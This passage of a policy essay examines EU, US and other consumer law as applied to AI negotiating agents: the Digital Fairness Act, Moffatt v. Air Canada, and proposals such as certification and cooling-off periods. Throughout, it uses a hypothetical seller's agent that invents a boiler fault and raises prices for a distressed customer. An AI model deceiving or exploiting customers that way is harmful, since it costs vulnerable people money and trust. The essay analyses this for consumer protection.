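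On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing the 2005 directive with a regulation that would apply directly in all member states. The proposal, the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), would keep the existing bans on misleading and aggressive practices. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that it would also let the Commission pursue some cross-border cases, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Parliament and the member states haven't yet taken positions, and the rules would apply only 12 months after entering into force, so they won't protect consumers this winter.

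The proposed EU Digital Fairness Act would change how the law treats a customer's distress. At present, authorities judge a practice from the viewpoint of vulnerable consumers only if the vulnerability comes from "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". The new wording adds any misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair judgment. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) welcomes the recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) is less satisfied, and points out that financial pressure, exhaustion or loneliness can also change how a person responds to a sales pitch. A tired customer with a cold house might well not qualify as vulnerable, because her circumstances may not be considered grave enough.

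An earlier proposal from DSA Observatory (2026) would have gone further by making it a breach of professional diligence in itself to exploit a digital vulnerability or a firm's digital advantage over the consumer. A consumer would not have to show that her judgment had failed, but firms would have to guess how much advantage is too much, since nearly every seller knows more than its customers.

The draft would ban personalized prices that are based on profiling and reasonably likely to cause harm, but only if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. Traders wouldn't have to collect extra data to find out. A firm that sets prices from postcodes could therefore avoid the ban by not checking whether its customers are vulnerable. A firm would find it harder to claim ignorance if its agent had just read about a consumer's sick mother.

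The best-known provisions on AI agents regulate agents that buy for consumers, so they don't protect a consumer negotiating with a seller's agent. According to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), by the law firm William Fry, consumers would choose on first use whether to confirm every contract, only some contracts (such as those above a set price), or none. If the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract or has another conflict of interest, the agent would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation whatever the consumer chose. This rule would cover an assistant that sent a consumer to a heating firm for a commission. MLex's *Regulate autonomous AI agents under EU Digital Fairness Act, research paper says* (2025) reported that the legal scholar Christoph Busch had called for specific rules on agents that buy for consumers.

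### What American law catches

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive and unfair commercial practices. Under the Commission's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their decision. Inventing a boiler fault easily meets this test, and nobody has to show that the firm intended to lie.

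Under the Federal Trade Commission Act, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. An agent that raised prices for desperate people might qualify, since a small loss to each of many customers can add up to a substantial injury. The firm would reply that customers could have avoided the loss by calling another company. Only the Commission can enforce the Act, and in 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that it couldn't use the method it had most often used to recover money for consumers. An overcharged customer is more likely to rely on their state's consumer protection law, which usually lets them sue.

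Some state laws cover the price itself. Ohio's bans unconscionable sales practices and requires courts to consider whether the seller knew its price was far above the price similar consumers could readily get elsewhere. They must also consider whether the seller knowingly took advantage of someone's inability to protect her own interests. A heating firm that gives its agent local price data would have trouble denying that it knew the going rate.

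Courts throughout the country can also refuse to enforce an unconscionable contract, but they seldom do so over price alone. They usually look for both a lack of meaningful choice and unreasonably one-sided terms. In *Jones v. Star Credit Corp.* (1969), a couple on welfare had agreed to pay $900 for a freezer worth at most $300, and over $1,200 with credit charges and other extras. After they had paid more than $600, a New York court let them stop paying. The freezer's price before extras was at least three times its value, while the boiler repair costs 1.8 times the going rate, so a claim over the repair would be weaker. A lawyer would also cost more than the $400 at stake.

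State rules on hidden bots vary in how much a consumer has to show:

- California's 2019 law applies only if someone uses a bot with the intent to mislead a person about its artificial identity, in order to deceive her about the content of the conversation and encourage a sale.
- Maine's 2025 law is easier to use. A business may not let a chatbot mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human unless it tells her clearly that it isn't.
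- Utah's law generally requires an answer only when the consumer plainly asks, with stricter duties for some sensitive conversations.

Since November 2025, New York has required businesses that set prices with an algorithm using a customer's personal data to display a notice saying so next to the price. The notice doesn't show whether the price is higher or lower than usual. The Consumer Federation of America's *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends* calls agents "a dream scenario for surveillance pricing" because people give them more data and trust them more. For example, a customer haggling with an agent may volunteer her deadline and budget.

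Cooling-off rights are much weaker in the United States than in Europe. The federal rule gives buyers three business days to cancel certain sales made at home or at temporary locations such as hotel rooms. It doesn't cover sales made entirely online, so a buyer could not use it to cancel a contract made in a chat with a negotiating agent.

### Is the firm responsible for what its agent wrote?

US law already addresses the basic questions of whether a contract exists and who must honor it, so Anthropic's view that legal frameworks for AI models that transact on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet" is too strong on those points. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999, under which an automated agent can form a contract with a person even if no human at the firm reviewed the terms. The person is bound if she freely does something that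 she has reason to know will complete the deal. If she makes a mistake, such as typing 900 instead of 600, and the agent gave her no chance to correct it, she can undo the mistake by telling the firm promptly, provided she hasn't yet benefited from the deal.

The best-known case on a chatbot's false statements is Canada's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt used the airline's chatbot, which replied that customers could claim the reduced bereavement fare after traveling, within 90 days. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the reduced fare, but the airline refused because its actual policy didn't allow claims after travel. The airline pointed out that the chatbot had linked to a page with the correct rule.

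Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was more accurate than another. The tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

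A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided the case, so the decision binds no other court, but its reasoning fits the invented boiler fault well. Moffatt also had a screenshot, and that kind of evidence helps a customer more than most legal arguments. The decision doesn't protect customers from a hard bargain. If the chatbot had accurately quoted the full fare, Moffatt would have had no claim, despite grieving at the time.

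It is harder to hold a trader responsible for what its agent knew. The European rule on distress and the Ohio rule on prices both depend on what the trader knew, and perhaps nobody at the heating firm read about her mother. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court faced a similar problem with trading software that had sold one cryptocurrency for another at about 250 times the market rate. The majority looked at what the programmer had known and let the trades stand because he hadn't foreseen the error. Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades.

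If a court applied the majority's approach to a language model, the firm would escape liability, because no programmer knows in advance what a customer will type. But that case involved software that follows fixed rules, and a court could reasonably treat information in the firm's own chat records as known to the firm. Legislators could settle this in one sentence, and doing so would probably help customers more than another disclosure notice.

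### Proposals and what they would cost

Certification would require firms to have their agents tested before using them on the public. The law already covers some false advertising about agents. In 2025 the FTC finalized an order requiring DoNotPay to pay $193,000 because it had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether the product performed as well as a human lawyer. Certification could also check how an agent treats the people it negotiates with, using matched customers as in an audit. The running costs needn't be high, but each new model or prompt could require another test. A $20,000 test would add 20 cents per repair for a firm that does 100,000 repairs and $40 per repair for one that does 500, so small firms would either pay far more per customer or rent a certified agent from a large vendor.

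A best-price duty would require a consumer's agent to use reasonable diligence in seeking the best price, as US stockbrokers must. The duty works fairly well for shares because identical shares trade all day at public prices. Boiler repairs have no such prices, so the duty could at most require the agent to collect, say, three quotes. That takes time, and a customer without heating might prefer to pay more to have the repair done tonight. The duty also binds only the customer's own agent, and the heating firm's agent would owe the same loyalty to the firm.

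The law could require disclosure of the strength of each side's model, since Project Deal found that clients of weaker agents didn't notice their losses. This information would be easy to provide but could easily mislead, since even a flagship model, such as Qwen's, can be a poor seller. A more useful label would compare the average price the agent's customers paid with the going rate. Firms would object that this reveals their margins, and a firm that takes on difficult repairs would look expensive.

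A cooling-off period for contracts made with a negotiating agent would help Americans most, since Europeans mostly have one already. Suppose one customer in ten cancels after the firm has spent $80 on parts and scheduling. The other nine would each have to pay about $9 more to cover it. That seems a modest price for protection against a $400 overcharge, but only if cancellations stay rare. Urgent repairs need a different rule, because the work is finished before the period ends. One option is to copy the European formula for work in progress and cap the bill at market value if the customer complains within 14 days. Somebody would have to determine market value, and honest tradespeople would face some unjustified complaints.

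### A right to send an agent, or to reach a person

Firms can currently turn consumers' agents away. Zach Shefska, who heads the car-buying service CarEdge, compares such agents to the lawyers and estate agents people already use (Kern, 2026, *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot*). Shefska doesn't want to force every business to negotiate with every agent, and accepts that sellers need to verify who authorized one. But if a dealer would give a human shopper a written price, Shefska thinks it should need a compelling operational or security reason to refuse the same price to the shopper's agent. CarEdge sells the service of negotiating for shoppers through agents, so it would profit from such a right, though the argument doesn't depend on that.

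American courts have moved slightly in this direction. According to Legal 500, in August 2026 a federal appeals court lifted a preliminary order that Amazon had won against the shopping agent in Perplexity's Comet browser. On the evidence before it, the court held that, under the federal computer misuse law, the user who directs the agent is the one accessing Amazon's systems. The ruling makes it harder to treat a shopper's agent as an intruder, but it doesn't oblige Amazon to sell to the agent or bargain with it.

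A full right to be represented by an AI agent would burden sellers such as the anime shop that asked customers to stop haggling through AI. A rule could exempt small sellers or let them set one fixed price for everyone. It should also forbid firms from charging people more for using an agent, because otherwise firms could accept agents but cancel out their benefit with higher prices.

A right to deal with a human would also let people avoid facing a firm's agent alone. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) noted that the European Commission's consultation on the Digital Fairness Act listed customer service chatbots among the problems with digital contracts. Europeans buying financial services online have had such a right since June 2026. If the firm uses tools such as chatbots, they are entitled to human help before signing.

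The cost of letting customers speak to an employee depends on how many ask. If each conversation costs $10 and one customer in five wants one, the firm spends $2 more per customer. It is doubtful that customers would pay less as a result. The showroom salespeople Ayres and Siegelman studied were human, and they quoted Black men far higher prices than white men. An employee can help if a customer misunderstands the contract or the agent keeps repeating a false claim. To offer a lower price, the employee would need the authority and some reason to do so.

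### Would such rules raise prices?

Rules about personalized prices have the most uncertain effect. Suppose a heating repair costs the firm $300, and the firm has no close competitor. It has 100 customers, half of whom would pay up to $900 and half up to $500. If it must charge everyone the same price, it makes a profit of $30,000 at $900 and $20,000 at $500. It will therefore charge $900, and 50 people will go without heating. An agent that could tell the two groups apart could charge them different prices and sell to all 100.

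The result reverses if the second group would instead pay up to $700. A single price of $700 then earns $40,000, compared with $30,000 at $900. The ban saves each customer in the first group up to $200, and customers in both groups can still buy.

*Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (Dubé and Misra, 2023) used experiments on the prices that a recruitment website charged businesses. It found that personalized prices would have benefited more than 60% of customers but left customers as a whole worse off. A general ban on personalized pricing would therefore have raised prices for most of that firm's customers to protect a minority who stood to lose more. That may still be worthwhile if the minority are desperate people. A rule against using a disclosed hardship to raise a price avoids much of this problem, since the firm could still give discounts.

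In *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules*, Peters (2026) presents an objection from CCIA, a technology trade association, that the proposal duplicates existing law even though the Commission had promised to cut red tape. This is partly true for the boiler repair, because inventing a fault, concealing that the agent is a machine and the worst ways of exploiting distress are already illegal. Domínguez de Olazábal accepts that existing law often covers manipulative design, but replies that such design has still spread because regulators have to prove unfairness case by case. The Commission estimates that its measures could prevent €13.7 billion of consumer losses a year, including lost time. That figure covers everything from subscriptions to video games, and nobody has published an estimate for negotiating agents.

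Rules could also discourage agents that help weaker parties. A tenants' union offering a free assistant can't pay lawyers to check it in 27 countries, as a large retailer can for its sales agent. If the assistant has to stop and ask before every contract, some users will give up on it and others will click "yes" without reading. Domínguez de Olazábal fears the same outcome for the proposal's controls on addictive apps, which could end up like cookie banners. The Commission's draft is fairly sensible about assistants, because it allows one without conflicts of interest to act alone if its user wants that.

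Lawmakers could set stricter rules for sellers' agents at less cost to the people those rules are meant to protect. A ban on false statements adds almost nothing to the price of a repair from an honest firm, and firms required to keep transcripts and price limits would pay next to nothing for storage. Requiring human staff and repeated certification would be expensive, and firms would pass at least some of the cost on to customers, including those who had bargained well without these protections.
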